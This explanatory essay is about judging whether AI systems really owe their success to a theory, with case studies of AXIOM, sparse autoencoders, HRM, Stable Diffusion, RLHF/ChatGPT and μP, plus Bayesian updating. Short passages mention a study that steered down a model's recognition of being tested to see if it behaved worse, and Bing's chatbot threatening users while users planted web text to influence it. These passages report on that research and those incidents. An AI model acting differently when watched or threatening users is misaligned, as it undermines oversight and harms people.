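Without a deadline, a theory can remain promising for decades. A deadline that is too short mostly measures how quickly the claimant can fix software, which has little to do with whether the theory is true. The simplest method is to ask the claimant how long the work should take and add 50%. The agreement can allow one extension for causes outside the theory, such as a broken machine, if the claim stays the same. If the claimant asks for a second extension and a new definition of success together, the deadline no longer serves its purpose.

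A claimant's plan should include an intermediate result that is useful even if the money runs out. In 2025 Heins and colleagues named Atari and Minecraft as harder domains that AXIOM might reach once it could find its own assumptions. In June 2026, after a strategic review, VERSES announced that it intended to stop its AI research and look for other business opportunities (VERSES, 2026). Companies close laboratories for many reasons, so this decision doesn't show that active inference is wrong, but the harder tests now depend on somebody else taking up the code.

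### The judge

The claimant is the cheapest judge but the least convincing, and a critic who has already called the theory nonsense is no more so. A paid outside firm has time to run the test, but it depends on its client. Strangers who download the system and try it are hard to influence, though few will repeat a long experiment.

VERSES gave its paper, proofs and code to a data-science firm, Soothsayer Analytics. The firm's report, *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), describes ten new runs of AXIOM and DreamerV3 on every game. The scores closely matched the published ones. DreamerV3 beat AXIOM at Cross, scoring −29 to AXIOM's −67, and at Drive and Impact. The report says DreamerV3's leads in Drive and Impact were within 1 per cent, but its table shows gaps of 10 and 16 points.

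The validation did check whether the code produces the published numbers. But it left out BBF and used the company's games and one of the company's definitions of competence, so it could not show whether the contest was a good one. Its independence is also unclear, because the title page of the "Independent Validation Report" lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, while the press release places him at Soothsayer. One of these may be a mistake, but readers need to know who employs him.

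ARC Prize has a similar difficulty, because AI companies sponsor the foundation that grades their models. It deals with this through published rules. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden problems, and a panel of outside academics audits its procedure. Under its testing policy, staff and board members disclose any personal interest in a company and withdraw from decisions about that company's results. Sponsors cannot have a result delayed or deleted.

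Two people arguing on a forum can't set up an academic panel, but they can ask someone they both trust to judge the test, agree on the fee before the first run, and let that person publish the result whichever way it goes.

### What to write down beforehand

Once the results are in, both sides will find reasons to focus on the numbers they like. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM's average reward was "higher, or on par" in every game, but their table shows it scoring −68 in Cross, where DreamerV3 scored −27. Nothing suggests bad faith, since the paper includes both figures, and "on par" can be read loosely when scores vary from run to run. But if they had first stated how many games AXIOM needed to win against both opponents, readers would have known whether its six wins were enough. Six would have fallen short of a target of eight but clearly met a target of more than half.

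The record of the test should name one main measure and the result that counts as a pass. It should also specify how to treat a partial success, because a claimant who promised to halve the data and cut it by a third has found something, though not what the theory predicted. Finally, it should limit the number of attempts. A claimant who can try a hundred versions and report the best will get a good score on many tasks by luck.

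### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, have argued unusually openly about how to test their own tools. For several years their most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a sentence, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, none of which means much on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list using only a few of its many thousand "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. If the features are the model's real concepts, researchers should be able to use them to detect a concept in a text and to make the model talk about it.

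Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which favoured the autoencoders. The detection test measured how often a method ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The autoencoders averaged about 0.70, while a far simpler method averaged about 0.94. That method subtracts the model's average activity on examples without the concept from its average activity on examples with it.

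For the control test, called steering, a second model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instructions, and reading fluently. A low mark on any of these pulled down the overall score. Steering with autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2, while asking the model in the prompt to include the concept averaged about 0.9.

The test conditions explain part of the result. The simple detection method had labelled examples of each concept, whereas the autoencoder had only feature descriptions, which were often poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose to about 0.92, but steering did not improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) responded to the steering result in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads,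 and others affect what it writes. Removing features that had little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, close to the performance of methods that learn from labelled examples.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had more reason than most to want sparse autoencoders to work, having trained and released a large collection of them. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that is quick to train. It did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar messages. A detector built from a few autoencoder features did well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders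 on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team gave this research a lower priority.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended sparse autoencoders by changing the task. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a simple probe, which will be hard to beat. An autoencoder is useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. This is a fair restatement because it narrows the claim and can still be proved wrong. A judge could hide an odd habit in a model, then compare how many teams find it in a day with autoencoders and how many find it just by reading the model's answers.

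In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues proposed that researchers choose a task that bears on AI safety and has a measurable result, try the simplest method first, and turn to complicated ones only where that fails. In one of their examples, researchers at Anthropic used a simple steering method to weaken a model's internal signs of recognising a test, then checked whether it behaved worse.

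In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, citing progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of their computations. The disagreement is partly about timing. Usefulness on today's tasks is a good test of a tool meant for use today, but applied to a long project it may reward methods that work now over ones that would lead further. A team with the longer aim can still name an intermediate result, such as an account of one behaviour good enough to predict what the model will do on untried inputs.

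### When building is cheap

Until recently, someone making a technical claim could reasonably say that building a system would take a team of programmers. Coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision, have weakened that excuse. Programmers used to warn one another against rewriting a large program in a new language. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes such a rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript that he originally wrote in Zig.

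A programmer who rewrites an existing program can also compare the new version with the old one on thousands of inputs and give an agent each difference to fix. Someone with a new theory of the mind has no existing program to compare against, but the agent will still produce something. If asked to build an engine for "recursive coherence", it will probably write an ordinary neural network and name the parts after the theory. The program may run well even though all the ideas that make it work come from textbooks.

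Readers can now ask more people for a working system, including those who can't program, but they should be less impressed by a polished demonstration. Training a large network still takes a lot of computing, and researchers studying whether people benefit from a system still have to wait for participants to use it.

The saving helps the judge most. Heins and colleagues made their ten games with the help of a language model, and a judge can make new ones the same way. Because coding agents are cheap, the judge can also run a baseline that hardly anyone could afford before, giving the claimant's agent the same task and budget but not the theory. If the result is as good as the claimant's system, the claimant has shown only that the agent is capable.

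### A test agreement

In this imagined case, Margit Solberg, a retired engineer, claims that intelligence is recursive coherence, and a reader named Paul Iyer doubts it. They have agreed to test the claim about arithmetic.

1. Claim. A network trained with Solberg's rule, which penalises answers that contradict one another, learns to add five-digit numbers from half as many examples as the baseline needs.

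2. Task. The judge's program produces the sums. Learning means at least 95 per cent correct on 10,000 new sums. After both sides have handed in their code, the judge repeats the test on a second kind of arithmetic, which the judge chooses and keeps secret until then.

3. Scale. Every network has 1 million parameters. The judge repeats the main test with 10 million.

4. Baseline. Iyer tunes an ordinary network of the same design. The judge also asks a coding agent that has not seen the theory for the most economical learner it can build. The better of the two is the baseline.

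5. Resources. An example is a sum with its correct answer. Each side may also use as many sums without answers as it has examples. Each has the same computing time per run, may try forty settings on practice sums, and may use the same coding agent.

6. Measure. The judge finds the smallest number of examples, in steps of 1,000, from which the baseline learns the task in eight runs out of ten. Solberg's method then gets half that number and passes if it learns the task in eight runs out of ten. If it fails, the judge tries it on three-quarters of the number and reports a success there as a partial result.

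7. Deadline. Solberg expects to need eight weeks and has twelve. She may have four more if equipment fails. Neither side may change the claim.

8. Judge. The judge is a doctoral student in machine learning who has never worked for either side. Solberg and Iyer each pay half of a fixed fee before the first run.

9. Record. Both sides post this agreement publicly before anyone trains a network. The judge keeps the code and the results of every run, including failures, and publishes them within two weeks of the deadline.

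10. Consequences. If the method passes the main test, Iyer reads the whole theory and publishes a review. If it fails, Solberg puts the result at the top of the page where she presents the theory. Both accept that a pass supports the training rule for the arithmetic and the sizes tested, and that the larger claim about intelligence would need tests of its own.

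## Checking whether the theory produced the system

Suppose Margit Solberg's network passes its test and learns to add from half as many examples as the baseline. She will credit recursive coherence. Paul Iyer may suspect that her network gained from practising on the extra sums that came without answers, which an ordinary network ignores, and that any other way of using those sums would have worked as well. Under their agreement, the test settles whether her method works. Four checks can help them find out why it works.

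1. Remove the part of the system that came from the theory, or replace it with something ordinary, and measure again.
2. Look for a record, older than the result, in which the claimant predicted it.
3. Find out whether anyone reached the same result without the theory.
4. See whether the theory has led to results on other problems.

The first check is an ablation, like running AXIOM without its information-seeking term. A careful ablation changes one thing and keeps the data, computing time and tuning the same. Replacing a part is usually better than deleting it, because deleting it also makes the system smaller, which alone may make it do worse. Solberg could replace her rule with one that trains the network on its own most confident answers, an old method that uses the same unanswered sums but doesn't involve coherence.

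Ablations can understate or overstate a part's importance. If two parts do the same job, a system might score 80 with both, 78 with either one alone and 50 with neither, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. A part can also look more important than it is because engineers have adjusted the rest of the system to suit it. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, two machine-learning researchers, describe an example in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Engineers alter the design of a network until gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting its parameters in small steps, can train it. A faster training method may then give worse results on new data because the engineers chose a design that suits the old one.

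The other checks mostly require searching published work, which is quick if the claimant posted a prediction in advance, as Solberg did in her agreement with Iyer. If other people built the same thing without the theory, the theory may still be true, but the system is much weaker evidence for it. Results on other problems help distinguish a theory from a lucky recipe, though thousands of people can copy a recipe without using the reasoning behind it.

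### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, presented a small network inspired by the brain in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Sapient says the brain works at several speeds, so the network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, it reportedly scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, then applies it to a new grid.

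The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32 per cent, nine points lower than on the public puzzles. The foundation considered this drop to be on the high side of normal, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. It would have expected a model that had overfitted the public puzzles to score 10 per cent or less. The system therefore worked, and was impressive for its size. The foundation then tried to find out which part of the system was responsible for the score.

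The program first makes many versions of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring it. The two modules pass their work back and forth to produce an answer, and an outer loop feeds that answer back in for refinement up to 16 times. The program then takes a vote among its answers to the different versions. The foundation changed these parts separately and measured the score on the public puzzles.

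| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind chatbots) of the same size | Stays within about 5 points |
| Cut the outer loop from two passes to one | Falls by 13 points |
| Train on the 400 evaluation puzzles and leave out the 560 others | Falls from 41 to 31 per cent |
| Make 30 versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Stays within 4 per cent of the best |

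The brain-inspired pair of modules contributed little. With a single pass through the outer loop, the transformer matched them, although nobody had tuned it and it used less computing. The outer loop mattered far more, since going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Engineers had reached that part without a theory of the brain, even if the brain also goes back over its own work, as Sapient could argue. The Universal Transformer, a design from 2018, already had a refinement loop and a learned rule for when to stop.

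Most of the remaining score came from training on the examples that accompany each evaluation puzzle. This was not cheating, because the model never saw the answers it had to give. But as ARC Prize explains, the model mostly learns each puzzle's rule during training, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifying code it has not trained on. This is very different from the general-purpose reasoning that was the goal of Sapient's paper.

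A simpler system soon supported the same conclusion. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two modules with one two-layer network of about 7 million parameters and does not rely on the biological argument. She reported 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, more than Sapient had claimed with a network four times the size. Her paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards.

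Other researchers also tested the repeated refinement that the successor is named for. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the network reaches most of its final accuracy at the first step of refinement. Voting over 1,000 versions of a puzzle adds 10.75 points, and replacing the puzzle's code with a blank or random one reduces the score to zero. Refinement seems to help mainly by making the network learn better. When the foundation trained Sapient's model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one, the model still scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. An ablation of the finished model can't reveal this benefit, so anyone who runs an ablation has to decide whether to remove the part before or after training.

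Later work on the model has left out the brain. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the model as a single module that runs several times, because ablations had shown that the division into two was unimportant. With several improvements, the model's accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent. Thinking about the brain may have helped Sapient's researchers build a system that others found worth improving, but the system is very weak evidence that the brain's hierarchy is the key to reasoning.

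### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion has a better claim to come from a theory. Its central idea comes from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2015) proposed slowly destroying the structure in a picture, as diffusion destroys the drop, and training a network to reverse the process.

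The noising half needs no learning. The program stores a photograph as a list of numbers between −1 and 1. At each step *t* it shrinks every number slightly and adds a little random noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the picture after *t* steps, ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and β_t sets how much noise to add at step *t*. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the photograph and the noise have equal weight after about 260 steps. By the end, the photograph's weight is about 0.006, and a viewer sees only noise.

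Going backwards is harder, because nobody can write down a formula for turning noise into a photograph. But according to the physics, if each noising step is small enough, the reverse step has the same mathematical form, a bell curve. The task therefore splits into a thousand manageable steps, and for each one the network has to learn only where the curve is centred and how wide it is (Ho and colleagues fixed the width in advance).

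Ho and colleagues trained the network with a program that repeatedly picks a photograph and a step at random, adds the right amount of noise for that step all at once, and has the network estimate the noise. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. To turn pure noise into a new picture, the program subtracts a small part of the noise the network estimates, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats this a thousand times.

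Someone who applied the build test in 2016 would have found a working system, with public code, that nobody had much use for. On images of handwritten digits, it scored 317 bits, on a measure where higher is better. An adversarial network, a rival design from 2014, scored 325, and a perfect model would have scored 349. The system held the record for "dead leaves", artificial pictures made of overlapping circles, and it could fill a 100-by-100-pixel hole in a photograph of tree bark. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it needed up to 5.4 bits to encode each colour value, while Gated PixelCNN, a rival published in 2016, needed 3.03.

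The theory would have failed the strong form of the test at that point, since the system made nothing people wanted and a newer method had beaten it. It would have done better on the moderate form. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had promised a method that could learn many kinds of data and still be practical to train, and they had shown one working on spirals, binary sequences and photographs. This gave a reader in 2016 reason to think the physics contributed to the results. But they had not said how good the pictures would become, or when, so the reader had almost no reason to expect Stable Diffusion.

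The usual measure, bits per colour value, would also have misled that reader for years. In 2020 Ho and colleagues produced better pictures than most rivals, yet their model needed up to 3.75 bits, compared with 3.03 for Gated PixelCNN. More than half of their model's bits described details too fine for people to notice. If the two sides had agreed in 2016 on a target of 3.03, the 2020 model would have failed too.

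The theory gave Ho and colleagues a working procedure, but they got their best pictures by departing from its formula. In an ablation, they measured picture quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The network scored 13.51 when trained on the objective derived from the theory, and 3.17 when they dropped the weights that the theory assigns to the different steps. The second score was a record for CIFAR-10 pictures made without category labels. The simpler objective puts less emphasis on pictures with hardly any noise, so training focuses on harder cases.

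In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a similar method by drawing on statistics rather than the 2015 theory, though their way of generating pictures also has roots in physics. They trained a network on noisy pictures to estimate which small changes would make a picture more probable, and generated pictures by following those estimates. Their FID on CIFAR-10 was 25.32. Ho and colleagues showed that the two methods have almost the same training objective, and counted this among their main contributions. So someone would probably have built a picture generator of this kind without the thermodynamics, perhaps a little later.

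Several further ideas separate the 2020 model from the program that people ran at home. In December 2021 Robin Rombach and colleagues applied the noising and denoising to a compressed version of the picture instead of the picture itself. In Stable Diffusion, a separate network compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48-fold reduction. This is much of the reason an ordinary graphics card could run the program after its release in August 2022. Another network turned the user's description into numbers that guide the denoising, and the training data came from an enormous collection of captioned pictures on the web. None of these ideas drew on thermodynamics. A text-to-image program didn't need diffusion either, since OpenAI's first DALL·E, announced in January 2021, produced pictures piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text.

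The strongest evidence for the theory is that diffusion models work on data other than images. According to Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, people have used them to generate video, design proteins and materials, and forecast the weather. A trick that happened to suit photographs probably would not have worked on proteins. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argued in 2015 that the method should be able to fit data of any form, so these successes also loosely confirm a prediction.

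### ChatGPT

The idea most often credited for ChatGPT concerns how to give a machine a goal. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define in a formula or demonstrate themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a machine could learn from such judgments. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that fitted the choices:

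P(the person prefers A to B) = e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, the person should choose clip A about 88 per cent of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot had learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022. People first wrote good answers for GPT-3, the company's large language model, to imitate. Others ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.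 For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way on conversations, in November 2022.

GPT-3 was trained without the written answers or the rankings, so the comparison with it doesn't show how much the rankings added, even though the hundredfold difference in size makes the effect of human preferences look enormous. Isolating the effect of the rankings requires a comparison with a model trained only to imitate good answers.

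Christiano himself thought the rankings had added little. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) that the work had been worth doing, mainly as a step towards harder research on alignment, but that for commercial purposes imitation "works nearly as well". In the comments he compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, tuned only by imitation, and text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF, and found a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded more because it was designed as an assistant for ordinary users, was easy to try, and reached a public that didn't know how good language models had already become. He expected that training on good conversations alone would have had a very similar effect.

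A critic argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also argued that companies could not easily have gained the same control over a chatbot through imitation, especially the control needed to stop it from saying controversial things. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

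Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a poor substitute for the missing ablation. Microsoft released it in its search engine in February 2023, and users soon got it to threaten and insult them. Relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the critic called it "economically unviable" and took this as proof that RLHF mattered. A further comment made the sound point that Christiano's comparison could have missed the effect, because average scores on tame questions are a poor guide to how a program behaves when people set out to provoke it. But the commenters were guessing about the chatbot's training, and it could also search the web, where users deliberately planted text to influence it.

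The two sides also argued about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought it was bound to come eventually. The critic replied that no other company working mainly on capabilities had set up its own version, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

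An earlier failure shows how much RLHF depended on the underlying model. In mid-2017 Christiano, with help from his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford, tried RLHF on the language models of the day, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. RLHF for language would have failed the build test at that point. The method needed a model that already wrote well, and GPT-3 got that ability from training on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, mostly from the web.

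Nobody worked out from a theory of language or mind that training on so much text would help. The closest thing to a theory was a set of measured regularities called scaling laws. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing grow. GPT-3, announced that May, roughly continued the curve. The scaling laws do better on the check for prior prediction than most theories of intelligence, but they don't explain why the curve has its shape.

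Companies have since added other kinds of training, in which a program checks a model's answers to math or coding problems, so human preferences now guide a smaller share of a chatbot's training. Whether training on those preferences makes a system safe is a separate dispute. ChatGPT supports the claim that people can teach a machine by comparing its outputs, which the backflip had already shown, but it doesn't particularly support any account of how minds work.

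### Maximal update parametrization

Choosing the learning rate for a large neural network is a problem that theory clearly helped solve. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the network's parameters, and engineers have to choose it before training. Training takes far too long if the rate is too low and breaks down if it is too high. Engineers can find a good value for a small network by trying dozens, but the largest models cost so much that a company can afford only one full training run, so the rate has to be right from the start.

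In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to find the setting on a small network and use it on a large one. Their method, maximal update parametrization or μP, depends on how sums grow as a network gets wider. Each unit multiplies the signals from the *n* units in the layer before it by parameters called weights, then adds up the products. The weights start out random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only like √n. Engineers have long compensated for this growth by giving wider networks smaller starting weights.

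Training adjustments don't cancel in the same way, because they all push the unit's output in the direction that reduces the error. Their combined effect therefore grows in proportion to *n*. Adam, the most popular training method, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each adjustment, whatever the network's width, so a single adjustment changes the unit's output by about *n* × η. To keep that change the same in a network ten times as wide, an engineer has to divide η by ten. If 0.01 is best for the inner layers at a width of 256, it should be about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. The full recipe has separate rules for the first and last layers. It lets every layer learn as much as possible without the changes growing out of control as the network widens, which explains the name.

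The theory's contribution is easy to isolate here, because a programmer can train the same networks with and without μP. Yang and colleagues did this with transformers of many widths. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate changed as the networks grew, so a value chosen on a small network was wrong for a large one, but under μP the best rate stayed almost the same. They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This version did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training run.

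The prediction also came before the result. Yang and Hu derived the recipe in 2020 from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, which implied that good settings should carry over between widths. If the best learning rate had still changed with width under μP, readers would have had good reason to doubt that the mathematics described real networks.

Engineers evidently knew, without the theory, that larger models need lower learning rates. In OpenAI's published settings for GPT-3, the learning rate falls from 0.0006 in the smallest version to 0.00006 in the largest, a tenfold drop for a sixteenfold increase in width. (Depth and other settings changed too, so the two ratios need not match.) But engineers had no rule for setting the right rate for each layer, and a wrong guess could waste a training run that cost millions of dollars.

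The chip company Cerebras used μP in 2023 to train a series of public language models, which shows that people outside the original group could benefit from it. Beyond width, the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that settings often also carried over to deeper networks and longer training, though the theory did not guarantee this. Settings meant to stop a network from memorising its data did not carry over reliably. When Yang and others extended the mathematics to depth in 2023, they found a clean rule for simple networks but obstacles for networks built like transformers.

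μP produced no new chatbot, only a cheaper way to train other people's models. An engineer at any AI company could see the value of that, and could test it in an afternoon on small networks.

### Alchemy and the place of theory

Machine-learning researchers have argued in public about whether their field needs theory. The best-known quarrel began in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's largest conference, where Rahimi and Recht received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy", meaning that researchers kept accumulating tricks that worked but didn't know why they worked.

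Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and cited the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. Theorists, he argued, prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only when they become important in practice. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years on similar grounds. There was ample evidence that the networks worked, but nobody could prove that training them would succeed. LeCun compared this neglect to looking for lost keys under a street lamp despite knowing they are somewhere else.

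LeCun's history is largely right, but his radio example also supports the case for theory coming first. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied in the 1860s that radio waves should exist, about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. LeCun's reply is stronger on neural networks. A community that had demanded a theory before taking a system seriously would have thrown away its best method, which is the opposite of the mistake that the build test can cause.

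*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the quarrel, makes a comparison that is less favorable to LeCun. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often likens the field's early history to alchemy. Before Claude Shannon and others gave the subject a mathematical basis, designers could point out that nobody had broken their ciphers, but those ciphers were later broken. Success on the cases people have tried is reassuring for a photo filter, but much less so for a system that someone will attack.

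Rahimi and Recht then explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they meant above all "better empiricism", not theorems. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that explain a result, instead of trying things until one works. They did not want to slow invention down. Rahimi had even meant to praise batch normalisation, a trick that speeds up training for reasons nobody understood, but stage fright made him leave out the sentence saying how well it works. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed ablation, in which researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and test whether it still works. LeCun did not object to this. He had agreed from the start that the field needed to understand its methods better, and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself.

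Theorists have since become more confident. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, from April 2026, argues that a theory of how networks learn is already taking shape, and answers common objections that such a theory is impossible or unimportant. A summary of the paper lists five lines of work that support this argument, including theories of training settings, such as μP. According to the summary, all five describe training in broad statistical terms and make numerical predictions that could turn out false.

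Sceptics can point out that little of this has affected the most advanced models. In a comment on *Quick paper review*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader called the existing theory "fairly impressive" but sterile for the largest language models. The reader concluded that theorists are looking in the wrong place and should study the data instead. μP is an exception, but it fits the reader's diagnosis because it helps engineers set the learning rate but not choose training data. A theory of data could earn the same sort of credit as μP if its author specified which documents to add and predicted how much they would improve the model before an expensive training run, and someone then trained the model both with and without them.

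## How far a success or a failure should change your estimate

Before the test, Paul Iyer might have given Margit Solberg's theory a 2 per cent chance of being true. If her network then passes, and the ablations suggest that her rule was responsible, he should raise that figure. He can use Bayes's theorem to calculate the new figure from his earlier estimate, the chance that the network would pass if the theory is true, and the chance that it would pass if the theory is false.

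The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. An estimate of 2 per cent is 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or odds of 1 to 49. A judge who sees a result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the theory is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

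The judge turns odds back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. "False" covers every way the theory could be wrong, including the case where the system works for a reason the claimant never thought of.

### Three demands on the same theory

The table gives invented figures for three claimants whose theories all start with a 2 per cent chance of being right. The first has to build a small system that beats a tuned baseline. The second works alone, and a reader has told him to build a system like ChatGPT. The third is a rich laboratory that says its successful product came from its theory.

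| Demand | P(success if true) | P(success if false) | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small system that beats a tuned baseline | 0.5 | 0.05 | 17% | 1.1% |
| A ChatGPT from a lone author | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 67% | 2.0% |
| A successful product from a rich laboratory | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9% | 1.2% |

In the first case, success has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10, which raises the odds that the theory is true from 1:49 to 10:49. That is a probability of about 17 per cent, which is lower than many people expect. Among 1,000 claimants like Solberg, 20 have true theories and 980 have false ones. Half of the true theories and 5 per cent of the false ones lead to a success, so 10 of the 59 successes come from true theories. Of the 941 failures, 10, or about 1.1 per cent, come from true theories.

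The lone author's test looks far more demanding, and a success would multiply the odds that the theory is true by a hundred. But a reader would have to challenge about 34,000 such people to expect one success. The author would almost certainly fail to build a ChatGPT whether the theory was true or false, so a failure is very weak evidence against it. The ratio for failure is 0.999 ÷ 0.99999, which lowers the estimate from 2 per cent to 1.998 per cent.

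Large networks trained on a lot of data often work well whatever their makers believe about the mind, so a good product only doubles the odds that the laboratory's theory is right. A failure would lower those odds about as much as it would lower Solberg's, because the laboratory would have failed despite having every advantage. A success would be stronger evidence for the theory if the laboratory also published an ablation comparing two models of the same size, since scale alone can't explain a difference between them.

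### When the inputs change

The figures in these examples are guesses. The next table changes one input of the first case at a time to show which guesses matter.

| Change | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1.1% |
| A false theory succeeds 1% of the time instead of 5% | 51% | 1.0% |
| A false theory succeeds 20% of the time | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| A true theory succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
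| The starting estimate is 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| The starting estimate is 10% | 53% | 5.5% |

How far a success should raise your estimate depends mostly on how often false theories succeed. A judge can partly measure this by giving the task to twenty or thirty coding agents that don't have the theory and counting how many beat the baseline. A failure should lower your estimate by an amount that depends mostly on how often true theories succeed, which is harder to measure because nobody has a set of theories known to be true to test. The claimant's forecast can help with this. If Solberg says before the test that she is 90 per cent sure of passing, she has agreed to let a failure count heavily against her theory.

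People argue most about the starting estimate. Someone who has read fifty worthless theories from strangers will start lower than someone who has read three, and neither has a precise figure. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio and each apply it to their own odds. A second success would also bring their estimates closer together. If Solberg's rule then passed an unrelated test with the same ratio, an estimate that started at 2 per cent would reach 67 per cent. Running her program again on the same kind of sums would raise the estimate much less, because whatever made the first run succeed would probably make the second succeed too.

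### Hearing only of successes

These calculations assume that the judge hears about failures as well as successes. On the internet that is seldom true, because a claimant whose program fails usually says nothing and starts on another version.

Suppose a claimant makes twenty attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success if the theory is false, and reports only the best. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the theory is false. If it is true, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6 instead of 10, and the success should raise the estimate from 2 per cent to about 3. A reader who doesn't know about the other attempts would raise it to 17 per cent. If the claimant had made only five attempts, the estimate should rise to 8 per cent.

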